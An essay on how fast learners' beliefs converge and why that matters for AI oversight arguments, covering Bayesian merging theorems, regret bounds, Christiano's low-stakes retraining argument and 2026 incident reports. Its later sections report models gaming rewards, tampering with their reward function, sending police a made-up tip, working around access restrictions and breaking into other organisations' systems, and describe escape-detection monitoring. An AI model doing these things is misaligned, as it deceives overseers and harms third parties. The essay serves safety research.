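# Rates of belief convergence as a hidden premise in alignment and oversight arguments

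## What it means for beliefs to converge, and how fast they can

Many arguments that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe to train, supervise or trust depend on a learner reaching the truth in time. The learner is often the overseer, meaning the person, team or trained model that judges the system's behaviour and supplies its training signal. In other arguments it is the system itself, or another system that has to deal with it. Statisticians and game theorists know a good deal about when a learner's beliefs approach the truth, and something about how fast. The speed varies enormously with the learner's starting beliefs and the data.

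Suppose a hospital lets an AI system approve a hundred prescriptions a day, and a pharmacist reviews the decisions afterwards. The system has a fault that lets through a dangerous dose once in a thousand prescriptions. One argument for using the system is that the pharmacist sees the decisions, evidence of any fault builds up, and the hospital switches the system off once the evidence is clear, so the harm stays small. If the pharmacist needs seven weeks to recognise the fault, about five dangerous doses get through. If it takes sixteen months, about fifty do. In both cases the argument's premises are true and the pharmacist learns the truth, but a hospital that could tolerate five such doses and not fifty should accept the argument only in the first case.

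A rate assumption is the premise, stated or not, that a learner gets close to the truth fast enough, or slowly enough, for a safety argument to hold. A few arguments need slow learning because they rely on a machine staying uncertain, for instance about what people want, so that it keeps accepting correction.

Checking a rate assumption requires knowing who has to learn what and from which data, what the argument's deadline is, and which mathematical bound applies to that learner and under which conditions. In the hospital example, the pharmacist has to learn a failure rate from reviewed prescriptions, which is easier than learning why the system fails. The deadline is the number of dangerous doses the hospital can tolerate, which translates into a number of reviewed cases. Several bounds on the speed of learning exist, but a real overseer may not meet the conditions of any of them.

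### The Blackwell-Dubins theorem

*Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2018) traces the idea that forecasters come closer together as their information grows back to at least Bruno de Finetti in 1937. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the first general theorem in 1962.

In their setting, a learner watches an endless sequence of observations. One probability distribution, P, describes how the world produces the sequence, and another, Q, describes what the learner believes about it. After each observation, the learner updates Q by Bayes' rule, and P and Q then each imply a forecast of all future observations. The total variation distance between these forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

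Blackwell and Dubins proved that this distance goes to zero, with probability one under P, if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. This means that the learner's Q gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true P. The result is called merging of opinions. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) describes two ways to read it. The theorem is about agreement if P and Q are the beliefs of two people who watch the same data. It is about accuracy, which is what most safety arguments need, if P is the process that generates the data. The paper adds that absolute continuity is essentially necessary, since a learner that gives some probability to every finite history and merges with the truth must have met the condition from the start.

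The condition is stronger than it looks, because it covers events that depend on the entire infinite sequence. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with worked code, gives the example of two observers of a coin, one certain that it lands heads 30 percent of the time and the other certain that it does so 75 percent of the time. Any finite run of tosses is possible on either view, but each observer rules out the long-run frequency that the other expects, so the distance between their forecasts of the whole future stays at 1 forever. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) calls the condition "very natural (or even unavoidable)" on the Bayesian reading, where the theorem concerns somebody's beliefs, but restrictive outside it.

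Blackwell-Dubins merging is strong merging, which covers all future events, including statements about the infinite long run such as "the system never fails again". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a learner in a world where all ravens are black. If the learner initially gave the true process some positive probability, it becomes ever more certain that all ravens are black, even though it has seen only finitely many. Weak merging covers only the near future, meaning that forecasts of the next k observations converge for any fixed k.

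A coin example shows how much these notions differ. Suppose the true bias is 0.65 and the learner starts with a smooth prior over all values between 0 and 1. Its forecast of the next toss converges to 0.65. But the learner gives probability zero to the long-run frequency being exactly 0.65, as it does for every other exact value, while the true distribution gives it probability one. The distance between the learner's distribution and the true one over the whole future therefore stays at 1, as QuantEcon shows. Leike cites a proof by Daniil Ryabko that no single learner, whatever its prior, merges strongly with every possible bias.

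Weak merging is enough for an overseer who wants to predict how a system will behave over its next thousand cases, but confidence that the system will never do some particular thing requires the strong form. Most research has been on weak merging, which, as Noguchi (2015) notes, suffices for players who learn to reach an equilibrium in a repeated game. The subtitle of *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, "The Genericity of Weakly Merging Nowhere", means that a typical pair of priors does not merge even weakly. Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, introduced a weaker notion, almost weak merging, which allows bad forecasts to continue forever as long as the share of the time they take up tends to zero.

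These results don't give a rate of convergence. QuantEcon calls the Blackwell-Dubins theorem qualitative, because its condition, absolute continuity, only separates zero probabilities from positive ones. Learners who give the truth a probability of one in two and one in a billion both satisfy it, although the second may need far more data. The proof shows that the ratio between the probabilities that P and Q give to the data so far converges to a finite, positive limit, and that the forecasts merge as it does, but not how long this takes. The distance between the forecasts can also rise before it falls. In a five-outcome example in the QuantEcon lecture, the expected distance rises from 0.200 to 0.233 with the first observation, then drops to zero with the second.

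### Rates that hold at most times

*The speed of rational learning* (Sandroni and Smorodinsky, 1999) gives rates for weak merging. Under absolute continuity, the error in near-future forecasts falls at the rate 1/√t "with density one", where t is the number of observations. This means exceptions can keep occurring forever, but their share of the first t steps tends to zero. Conversely, if forecasts converge as fast as 1/t, absolute continuity must hold. Both rates are sharp, so absolute continuity alone cannot guarantee anything faster than 1/√t. If a learner's forecasts improve at a rate between 1/√t and 1/t, the learner may or may not have ruled out something true, though the paper gives extra conditions under which the 1/√t rate also implies absolute continuity.

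At a rate of 1/√t, cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many observations. QuantEcon computed an example with two observers of a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. One initially expects heads 11 percent of the time and the other 89 percent. The distance between their forecasts of the entire sequence of future tosses averages 0.52 after 100 tosses, 0.26 after 500, 0.18 after 1,000 and 0.06 after 10,000.

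That case is favorable to convergence. The lecture also includes a simulation of 80 coins whose chances of heads were drawn from the prior of the observer who expects few heads. After 2,000 tosses, about a third of the runs still had a distance of 0.30 or more. The five slowest coins all had a chance of heads below 0.004, where the optimistic observer's prior has almost no weight. Coins that almost never land heads are a fair model of systems that almost never fail, so these slow cases are the ones that matter for oversight.

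### A bound on total error

A more informative bound holds when one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right, an assumption learning theorists call realizability. Let w be the prior weight on the truth, which is the probability the learner gives the true hypothesis before seeing data. The learner forecasts with the weighted average of all its hypotheses, known as a Bayesian mixture.

The error measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses in nats how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another. Here it is the average, over data drawn from the true distribution, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the data's true probability to the probability the learner assigned.

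Leike gives the derivation in a few lines. The mixture Q contains the true hypothesis P with weight w. For any sequence of n observations, then, Q gives at least w times the probability that P gives, and the ratio P/Q is at most 1/w whatever happens. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the sequences that P produces, the KL divergence over n observations is at most ln(1/w). This divergence splits into a sum of one-step parts, because the probability of a sequence is a product of one-step probabilities and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The result is

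expected KL error at step 1 + step 2 + … + step n ≤ ln(1/w), for every n.

The learner's expected errors add up to at most ln(1/w), no matter how many steps it forecasts.

Suppose a learner gives the true hypothesis a prior weight w of 2^-100, as it might if the hypothesis takes 100 bits to write down. Then ln(1/w) is 100 × 0.693, or about 69.3 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a forecast that is off by more than 0.1 must have a KL error above 2 × 0.1², or 0.02 nats. The expected number of such forecasts, over an infinite future, is therefore at most 69.3 / 0.02, or about 3,470, even though the hypothesis started with a probability below 1 in 10^30. If the true process is deterministic, the learner can guess wrongly at most 100 times, because each wrong guess at least halves the probability it gives to the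 true sequence, and that probability can't fall below 2^-100.

For such a learner, the 1/√t rate follows from the same sum. Pinsker's inequality implies that the squared errors have a finite sum. If the error exceeded some multiple of 1/√t in a fixed share of all steps, the sum of squared errors would instead grow without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ….

A learner with a continuous range of hypotheses, such as all possible biases of a coin, cannot give positive weight to each of them. Its total error still has a bound, but the bound grows slowly with the number of observations. For example, Laplace's rule forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. Its total expected KL error over n tosses is at most ln(n + 1), or about 14 nats for a million tosses.

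### How much error, and when

The bound ln(1/w) limits how much error occurs, but not when it occurs. Suppose a machine produces one output a day, and the learner has two hypotheses about it. The first, "always safe", is that every output is harmless. The second, "safe until day N", is that every output is harmless before day N and harmful from then on. The second hypothesis is true, and the learner gives it weight w.

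Before day N, both hypotheses predict a harmless output with certainty, so harmless outputs don't change the odds between them. However many harmless days the learner has watched, it still gives the truth weight w on the eve of day N. When the harmful output arrives, the learner loses ln(1/w) nats in one step, rules out "always safe", and never makes another error. Its total loss equals the bound, whether N is ten or ten million. With a prior weight of 2^-100 on the truth and a longer list of hypotheses, the bound allows a hundred separate surprises, on any hundred dates, each an outcome to which the learner had given probability 1/2.

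Leike describes an extreme version under the heading "Converging Fast and Slow". Ray Solomonoff's prior is an idealised learner that no computer can run. It considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Measured by total errors, it converges fast, making at most about 1.4 errors on a computable sequence for each bit of a program that generates the sequence. But the probability it gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so a short program can predict that the pattern will break at an extremely late step, and that hypothesis keeps its weight until the step has passed.

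So an argument can use the bound directly if it tolerates a fixed number of mistakes whenever they occur, but not if it needs the learner to be right from some date onwards, unless something else rules out hypotheses whose predictions only start to differ late.

Vovk proves a related result without a prior and without any assumption about how the data are generated. Two forecasters announce probabilities at every step. Each faces a separate sceptic, who starts with one unit of money and bets at odds the forecaster regards as fair. The sceptics can bet so that the forecasters' accumulated disagreement, in a measure similar to KL divergence, always equals twice the sum of the logarithms of the sceptics' capitals. If the disagreement has reached 20, at least one sceptic has at least e^5 units, about 148, which is strong evidence against that sceptic's forecaster. If the disagreement keeps growing,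 the bets will therefore discredit at least one forecaster. An overseer with two rival models of a system could use this as a test, since it works on the actual data and at any finite time, but it also leaves open how long the models agree before their predictions diverge.

### How the data set the speed

When observations are independent, each one multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth therefore grows, on average, by the KL divergence between the hypotheses for one observation. Moving from even odds to 1000 to 1 takes ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, so the number of observations needed is approximately 6.9 divided by the divergence per observation.

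| True hypothesis | Rival hypothesis | Nats per observation | Observations to reach 1000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with bias 0.6 | Fair coin | 0.0201 | about 340 |
| Failure rate 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00140 | about 4,900 |
| Failure rate 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00067 | about 10,300 |
| Failure rate 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.0000014 | about 4.9 million |

Telling a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 takes about fourteen times as many observations as telling a coin with a bias of 0.6 from a fair one, even though the failure rates differ tenfold and the coin biases by only a fifth. This is because nearly every trial succeeds at either failure rate, and a success lowers the odds for the higher rate by less than a tenth of a percent, while a failure raises them tenfold. Almost all the evidence against the system therefore comes from its failures. At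 the higher rate, 4,900 trials contain about five failures, so an overseer who learns this way has to let roughly that many happen first.

This explains the two speeds in the hospital. At a hundred prescriptions a day, a pharmacist who reviews every decision sees 4,900 cases in seven weeks. One who reviews a tenth of them needs sixteen months to see as many, and in that time the system approves 49,000 prescriptions, about 49 of them for dangerous doses. These figures are averages, and individual runs vary widely when the evidence consists of only a few events. For example, a system that fails on average once in a thousand trials has a 37 percent chance of no failures in its first thousand.

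It takes more trials to show that a system is good than to show that it is bad. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, reaching 1000 to 1 odds against the higher rate takes about 10,300 trials.

Starting beliefs delay convergence less than one might expect. A learner that gives the truth a prior weight of 2^-100 has to gain 76 nats instead of 7, which takes about eleven times as many observations: some 3,800 tosses in the coin example and 54,000 trials in the failure example. By contrast, dividing both failure rates by a thousand makes learning a thousand times slower. If the data contain no cases on which the hypotheses differ, as before day N, the divergence per observation is zero and more data of the same sort do not help.

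### Regret

Another family of bounds, on regret, does not assume realizability. Regret is a learner's total loss over time minus the total loss of a comparison policy, usually the single fixed policy that turns out best in hindsight. A learner can have low regret without having learned the truth, as long as it does nearly as well as the comparison policy.

In the standard setting, the learner picks a point, such as the settings of a simple model, from a bounded convex set in each of T rounds. It then sees a loss function and incurs the loss at that point. The loss functions are convex (roughly bowl-shaped), and an adversary may choose them. Martin Zinkevich showed in 2003 that plain gradient descent, in which the learner moves a small step downhill after each round, has regret of order √T.

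For the proof, let D be the diameter of the set, G the steepest slope of any loss, η the step size, and T the number of rounds. If the learner loses more than the comparison policy in some round, convexity ensures that its downhill step moves it toward that policy, though it may overshoot. The squared distance between them falls by at least 2η times the excess loss, minus an overshoot term of at most η²G². Because the squared distance starts at no more than D² and cannot go below zero, the total excess loss over all rounds is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. Choosing η = D/(G√T) makes this bound DG√T, so average regret per round is at most DG/√T. With DG equal to 1, it is at most 0.01 after 10,000 rounds.

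Leike collects similar results for a Bayesian mixture that guesses the next symbol of a sequence. The mixture makes more wrong guesses than someone who knows the true process, but the expected excess grows at most like the square root of the number of errors that person makes. The square root arises only from outcomes that are nearly even. If the symbols are zeros and ones and the true probabilities always stay at least 0.1 away from one half, the expected excess is at most ln(1/w)/0.1, where w is the mixture's prior weight on the true process. For a weight of 2^-100, that is at most 693 extra wrong guesses, however long the sequence.

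Regret bounds also have weaknesses as support for safety. If every fixed policy does badly, a learner with no regret may do just as badly. Regret is a total over all rounds, like the KL error in the mixture bound, so the loss can be concentrated in a few of them. With DG equal to 1, the bound permits an excess loss of 1,000 over a million rounds, and all of it may fall in one stretch. The losses of neural networks are also not convex in their parameters, so the √T rate is at best a guide for them.

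### When the truth is not on the list

Realizability is hard to justify for an overseer whose subject is more complicated than any hypothesis the overseer can hold. For any given learner, there are sequences it cannot learn to predict. Leike repeats a construction by Shane Legg that takes any forecaster of zeros and ones and builds a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the forecaster gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is deterministic, yet the forecaster gets at least half of it wrong. A system that can predict its overseer's forecasts, and has a reason to make them wrong, could in principle behave this way.

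A more common failure is for beliefs to converge on a wrong answer. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk analysed a learner who starts with a set of candidate processes, none of which may match the true one, a framework that Bervoets, Faure and Renou call canonical. With independent data, the learner's beliefs typically concentrate on the candidate nearest to the truth in KL divergence. Suppose a coin has bias 0.7 and the learner considers only 0.5 and 0.9. The divergence from the truth is 0.082 nats per toss for 0.5 and 0.154 for 0.9, so beliefs concentrate on 0.5, and the odds in its favour pass 1000 to 1 after about 97 tosses. A learner with the right answer on its list needed 340 tosses to reach the same confidence about a coin of bias 0.6, so neither high confidence nor reaching it quickly is a sign of accuracy. The first learner's forecasts stay wrong by 0.082 nats per toss, so the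 total error grows without limit, whereas it never exceeds ln(1/w) for a learner whose list contains the truth.

"Nearest" also means nearest on the data the learner gets. A hypothesis that is right about all common cases and badly wrong about one case in a hundred thousand can have a tiny divergence, smaller than that of a rival that is slightly wrong everywhere. The divergence is the same whether the one case is harmless or catastrophic.

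One response is to use hypotheses that don't try to describe the whole world. *Learning incomplete models using dominant markets*, a forum post in agent foundations (the field that studies idealised reasoners), uses incomplete models, which make claims about some features of the data and leave the rest open. Given a countable list of such models, the forecaster converges, with probability one, to every model on the list that the true environment satisfies. The post presents this as an analogue of the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, with convergence in a weaker sense than total variation. An overseer could then learn a true regularity about a system without having the complete truth about it on the list, but the guarantee gives no bound on how long this would take.

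Even a learner whose prior has the truth in its support can fail to converge on it if the space of hypotheses is rich enough. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on the true parameter for almost every value of it. But "almost every" is relative to the learner's own prior, which gives the set of exceptions probability zero, and the truth may be in that set. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that such exceptions can matter in practice. In the problem they studied, as QuantEcon summarises it, a learner estimates the centre of a set of measurements whose errors follow an unknown distribution. The learner's prior over error distributions is a Dirichlet process, which is standard and very flexible. The true centre lies within the support of the prior, meaning that every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability, yet the learner's beliefs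 can fail to settle there however many measurements come in.

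## Retraining a system before its mistakes add up

The hospital in the previous section limits its losses by switching the system off. It could instead keep the system running, correct it after each batch of mistakes, and accept the harm done in the meantime. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned this idea into a general argument about training AI systems. He calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions can do serious or irreversible harm, so that all that matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

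Trained systems often behave badly after a distribution shift, when their inputs differ from those they were trained on. Christiano argues that in a low-stakes setting, developers don't have to foresee the new inputs. When the system makes mistakes, they can train it on the decisions it actually faced until it adapts. Each mistake does little harm, so the total harm during adaptation is small too. The remaining problem is to find a good objective, meaning a training signal that scores decisions correctly. Christiano proposed the low-stakes setting to isolate that problem, and he doesn't claim that the real world is low-stakes.

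The learner in this argument is the system itself. It has to learn which decisions would be made by an aligned system, one that does what its overseers want. Its data are the scores of its own past decisions. The deadline is when the accumulated harm from its mistakes becomes large compared with the value at stake.

### The bound

The goal, as Christiano states it, is for a system's total utility over T decisions to fall short of an aligned system's by at most O(ρk√T), where O means "up to a constant factor". Here ρ is the largest difference that any one decision can make to expected utility, assuming the system behaves as an aligned one would in all later decisions. The latency, k, is the number of decisions between an event and the retraining that takes account of it. If k is 1, the system learns from each decision before it makes the next. Later work on debate uses a bound of this kind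 in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy.

The derivation starts by splitting the total loss into single decisions. In history t, the actual system makes the first t of T decisions and an aligned system makes the rest. The total loss is the difference in expected utility between history 0, where an aligned system makes every decision, and history T, where the actual system does. This equals the sum of the T differences between neighbouring histories. Histories t − 1 and t are the same up to decision t, and an aligned system takes over after it in both, so they differ only in which system makes that decision. Each difference is therefore at most ρ, and the total is at most ρT, a trivial bound that holds even for a system that never learns anything.

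The same sum is the system's regret, with the aligned system as the comparison policy. If the losses are convex, the comparison policy is fixed, and k is 1, then gradient descent keeps regret to the order of ρ√T, by the argument in the previous section. Christiano works through only this case, but he expects longer latencies to be basically the same, and his formula multiplies the bound by k.

Suppose the worst possible decision costs $100, the latency is 1,000 decisions, and the system makes 100 million decisions. The system can do at most ρk, or $100,000, of damage before retraining accounts for that damage. Ignoring constants, the bound over the whole deployment is 100 × 1,000 × 10,000, or $1 billion, compared with a trivial bound of $10 billion.

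The ratio of Christiano's bound to the trivial one is k/√T, so his is tighter only when T exceeds k squared. With a latency of 1,000 decisions, T must exceed a million. If the hospital retrains its system once a week, at a hundred prescriptions a day, k is 700. Christiano's bound then doesn't improve on the trivial one until the system has handled 490,000 prescriptions, which takes more than thirteen years.

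### Learning from delayed feedback

Learning theory gives a better bound than this. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, trace the study of late feedback to a 2002 paper by Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich, who found a simple way to handle a fixed delay. Their method rotates decisions among k copies of the learner, so that each copy receives the feedback on its last decision before making another. Each copy makes T/k decisions and has regret of order ρ√(T/k), so the total regret is of order ρ√(kT). No algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case.

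A single learner can match it. Francesco Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows how a loose analysis can produce the extra factor in k√T. In the previous section's bound for gradient descent, D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, the second term accounts for overshooting. A crude treatment of delay multiplies this term by about k², which gives DGk√T at the best step size. A more careful treatment multiplies it only by k, which gives DG√(kT).

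In the $100 example, the sharper bound is about $32 million instead of $1 billion. The table gives the number of decisions after which each bound, ignoring constants, guarantees an average loss of at most a tenth of ρ.

| Latency k | Decisions needed under ρk√T | Decisions needed under ρ√(kT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 100 trillion | 100 million |

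The difference matters most for systems that many people use. Latency k is measured in decisions, so a busier system has a larger k for the same delay in days. Under k√T, a hundredfold increase in traffic makes the bound on average loss ten times worse. Under √(kT), traffic cancels out, and the average loss is at most ρ times the square root of the ratio of the delay to the length of the deployment. After a hundred weeks, the hospital that retrains weekly has an average loss of at most a tenth of ρ, whether it handles a hundred prescriptions a day or a million. The total loss still grows in proportion to the traffic.

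Ryabchenko and colleagues show that when delays vary, as they usually do, the regret bound is of order √T + √(total delay). Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, get roughly the same rate from an algorithm that doesn't need to know in advance how sharply the losses curve. When the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve enough everywhere, *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives a regret bound that grows only in proportion to the largest number of observations outstanding at once times ln T.

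All of these results need convex losses. In the basic setting of Ryabchenko and colleagues, the set of available policies and the slopes of the losses are also bounded, and the comparison policy is fixed. An adversary may choose the losses and the delays, but must do so before learning starts. A deployed AI system doesn't fit that last condition well, because its decisions affect which cases arrive next. If it hides its mistakes, it also affects how late the feedback comes.

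The learner must also receive the slope of the loss, which indicates which way to change. If it receives only a score for the policy it used, the bound becomes √(total delay) + T^(3/4)√n, where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of adjustable parameters. This improves on the trivial bound only when T exceeds n squared, which for a model with a billion parameters means more than 10^18 decisions. Developers of language models are in a better position because they can compute how each parameter affects the probability of an output, but they still learn the scores only of outputs the system actually tried.

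Overseers also can't score every decision, but Christiano has pointed out that they can score a random sample and scale up the result. If they score a share x, the bound on regret for the scored decisions is of order ρ√(xT). Expected regret over all decisions is 1/x times as large, so its bound is of order ρ√(T/x). Reviewing one decision in a hundred therefore makes the bound ten times as large as reviewing them all, provided the system can't tell which decisions the overseers will review.

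### Do neural networks keep adapting?

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so none of these theorems covers them. Christiano accepts this but expects the networks to behave similarly. If gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, he argues, it should fail for aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the useful comparison is with the best system that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method also needs an explanation of why an aligned system isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. Rohin Shah, who summarised the argument for his Alignment Newsletter, also thought that failures of gradient descent would probably affect both kinds of system equally.

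That is a good reply to the worry that alignment would make a system uncompetitive, but a weaker reply to the worry about harm. If the hospital's system adapts slowly to a new drug, the fact that an unaligned system would have adapted just as slowly doesn't make patients any safer.

Christiano said in 2021 that the experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory, and that he would revise his view if other experiments didn't. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported a partial exception in *Nature* in 2024. They trained standard networks on long sequences of changing tasks, and the networks gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better than a shallow network. Continually resetting a small share of little-used units prevented the decline. The result shows that repeated retraining doesn't by itself produce a √T rate. It doesn't show that a large model would stop adapting, because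 these networks were far smaller than current language models.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives some evidence on large models. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. The model had picked up the habit in other tasks, whose instructions did mention a reviewer. It was also adding too many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model. This is roughly how correction is supposed to work in a low-stakes setting.

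The model had adapted quickly in this case, but to faulty scores. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks with a scoring method attached) faster than it could check them. It froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and scores a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

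To find out what such faults can do, the company trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model attacked computer systems and tampered with its own reward function. The experiment supports Christiano's view that the objective is the main difficulty. It is also a problem for his argument, because a system with a bad objective can tamper with its training signal and prevent the retraining meant to correct it, which can turn a low-stakes setting into a high-stakes one.

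### A moving target and late feedback

The regret bounds compare the learner with one fixed policy. Christiano wants to compare each version of the system with an aligned version of equal ability, and that target changes as the system improves. He suggests similar methods can handle a comparison with the best modified version of the actual system. He would also accept a comparison with the single most capable aligned system at the end of training, though he expects that to be somewhat harder. This mismatch is more serious for iterated amplification, which a later section covers.

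Some decisions have consequences that nobody can judge for years. A few such cases can dominate a bound that depends on total delay. Suppose feedback on most of 100 million decisions arrives 1,000 decisions later, but feedback on 100,000 early ones arrives 50 million decisions later. If every delay were 1,000, the delay term would be about 316,000 in units of ρ. The slow cases raise it to about 2.3 million. Ryabchenko and colleagues describe limiting this effect by giving up on learning from the slowest cases and counting each as a full loss. The delay term then becomes 100,000 + 316,000, or about 416,000. This is an improvement only if the overseers can tolerate getting all 100,000 slow cases wrong.

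Christiano's own answer is to judge the system without waiting for outcomes. He concedes that nobody can compute the true utility of each decision, and proposes that the system should do as well as an aligned one in subjective expectation, given what is known at the time. This removes the long delay from k, but the bound now applies to regret as the overseers estimate it, not to actual regret. If a treatment looks good to them for ten years and then turns out to be harmful, their estimate of regret may have been low the whole time. The argument therefore depends on the overseers' beliefs being accurate before the outcomes arrive, which is another assumption about how fast beliefs converge, this time the overseers' rather than the system's.

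One commenter on Christiano's proposal made the related point that retraining shifts the task of generalising from the system to the training signal. The system can adapt to each new kind of input as it comes, so it never has to generalise far, but the training signal has to score those inputs correctly straight away.

### When harm can be reversed

The definition of ρ assumes that an aligned system takes over after each decision and repairs what it can. A reversible mistake therefore costs as much as its repair, but ρ includes the full loss from an irreversible one, however rare it is. In the example with a latency of 1,000 and 100 million decisions, a single possible decision that costs $10 million raises even the sharper bound to about $3 trillion.

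Decisions that are harmless individually can also make ρ large. Suppose a chemical plant has three safeguards, any one of which prevents an explosion, and a control system can switch them off one at a time. Switching off the first or second does almost no harm, since an aligned successor would switch it back on. But once two are off, switching off the third destroys the plant, and ρ has to be large enough to cover that decision. The system's ordinary decisions are therefore a poor guide to whether a setting is low-stakes, which depends on every situation the system can bring about before anyone corrects it.

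Christiano rules out such cases by assuming that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training process or seize control of resources from people. He adds that people's situation can still deteriorate badly in a low-stakes world if safeguards split every large change into thousands of small steps and people understand none of them. Retraining doesn't help in that case, because the overseers would score the harmful steps as good.

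Shah didn't expect the low-stakes assumption to hold in practice either. He liked it mainly because it sets distribution shift aside, so the reward function has to be good only on the inputs the system actually meets. He suggested that assuming the system is trying to optimise the true reward function could give a similarly clean problem. Christiano replied that this is unclear when there are several reasonable ways to extend a reward function to new inputs. The two agreed that the low-stakes version has the advantage of making an assumption only about the environment, not the AI system. This makes it harder for a researcher to assume away the difficulty that a proposed method is meant to solve.

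### Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano had already defended the idea behind the bound in a 2018 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment. Yudkowsky expected that training a system on human judgements would produce a function that mostly matches the intended one but has "squiggles", meaning inputs that look ordinary to the system but lead it to a badly wrong answer. People had already found many such inputs for image classifiers. Yudkowsky thought that no realistic increase in computing power would remove squiggles, and that a powerful system would run into them more often because its search for good plans produces unusual inputs.

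Christiano replied that poor performance on unfamiliar data is a problem if the data change, but that developers can then retrain on the new data and repeat the process. He thought all the evidence so far was consistent with neural networks achieving an online regret bound in practice. The unusual inputs that a system generates for itself also become part of its training data.

He granted that the problem is harder when even a few errors are unacceptable. One such error might be disabling the process developers rely on to correct the system. In such settings, he hoped to train a model that never fails catastrophically by teaching it to keep a wide margin around anything irreversible. That would require overseers who can recognise models that don't keep this margin, and a regret bound doesn't guarantee such overseers.

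Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less about the regret bound than about how much of the problem it covers. The bound allows any number of squiggles if the system rarely meets them or if each does little harm. Yudkowsky was concerned with systems so capable that a single squiggle could be fatal, and Christiano agreed that retraining alone is not enough for such systems.

Another participant asked what the bound guarantees after training ends. If a system's regret is 1,000 below the provable limit, it could get its next 1,000 answers wrong without violating the bound. Christiano agreed. He said developers can't feasibly use up this allowance during training, because they don't know the exact bound and can't find every mistake the system might make. He wanted only a guarantee about average performance over a long run of tasks. The participant then pointed out that the remaining errors might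 come after deployment, when human feedback could be very slow compared with how fast AI systems act. Christiano agreed again, and said this is true of any machine learning system.

### How long is the latency in practice?

Christiano defines k by how soon developers can train on past data. But developers can't correct a mistake until someone notices it, so k should include the time needed to detect the mistake, find its cause, and repair the training signal. Disclosures from 2026 give some idea of how long detection takes.

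On July 18, 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The agent had been instructed to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* (2026). Anthropic found the tip about ten weeks later, in late September, while reviewing its test records, and told the police on October 8. PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) reports that the police had flagged the tip as spam and it never reached detectives, but that they called the delay in telling them "unacceptable".

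The tip was one of several such cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, so these mistakes fit the low-stakes description.

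Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August, while gathering material for the independent evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in it, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, although the evidence was in the company's own records.

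Suppose a deployment lasts a hundred weeks and feedback on every decision arrives after the same delay. Ignoring constants, the sharper bound then allows an average loss of 32 percent of ρ if the delay is ten weeks, about 55 percent if it is seven months, and under 7 percent if it is three days, the amount of training that Anthropic discarded in February.

These percentages overstate the problem for ordinary mistakes, because most feedback arrives much sooner than in the slowest cases and a few late discoveries add little to the total delay. But they understate it in another respect, because the theorems assume that the system gets no feedback on a mistake until the correct feedback arrives. When nobody notices a mistake, the system may instead get a good score for completing the task, and training then makes the mistake more likely.

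Developers can shorten the delay by monitoring systems as they act. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic mostly reviewed its evaluations after they had run, using automated checks on a sample of transcripts. It has since added a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This reduces ρ as well as k, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour the classifier recognises.

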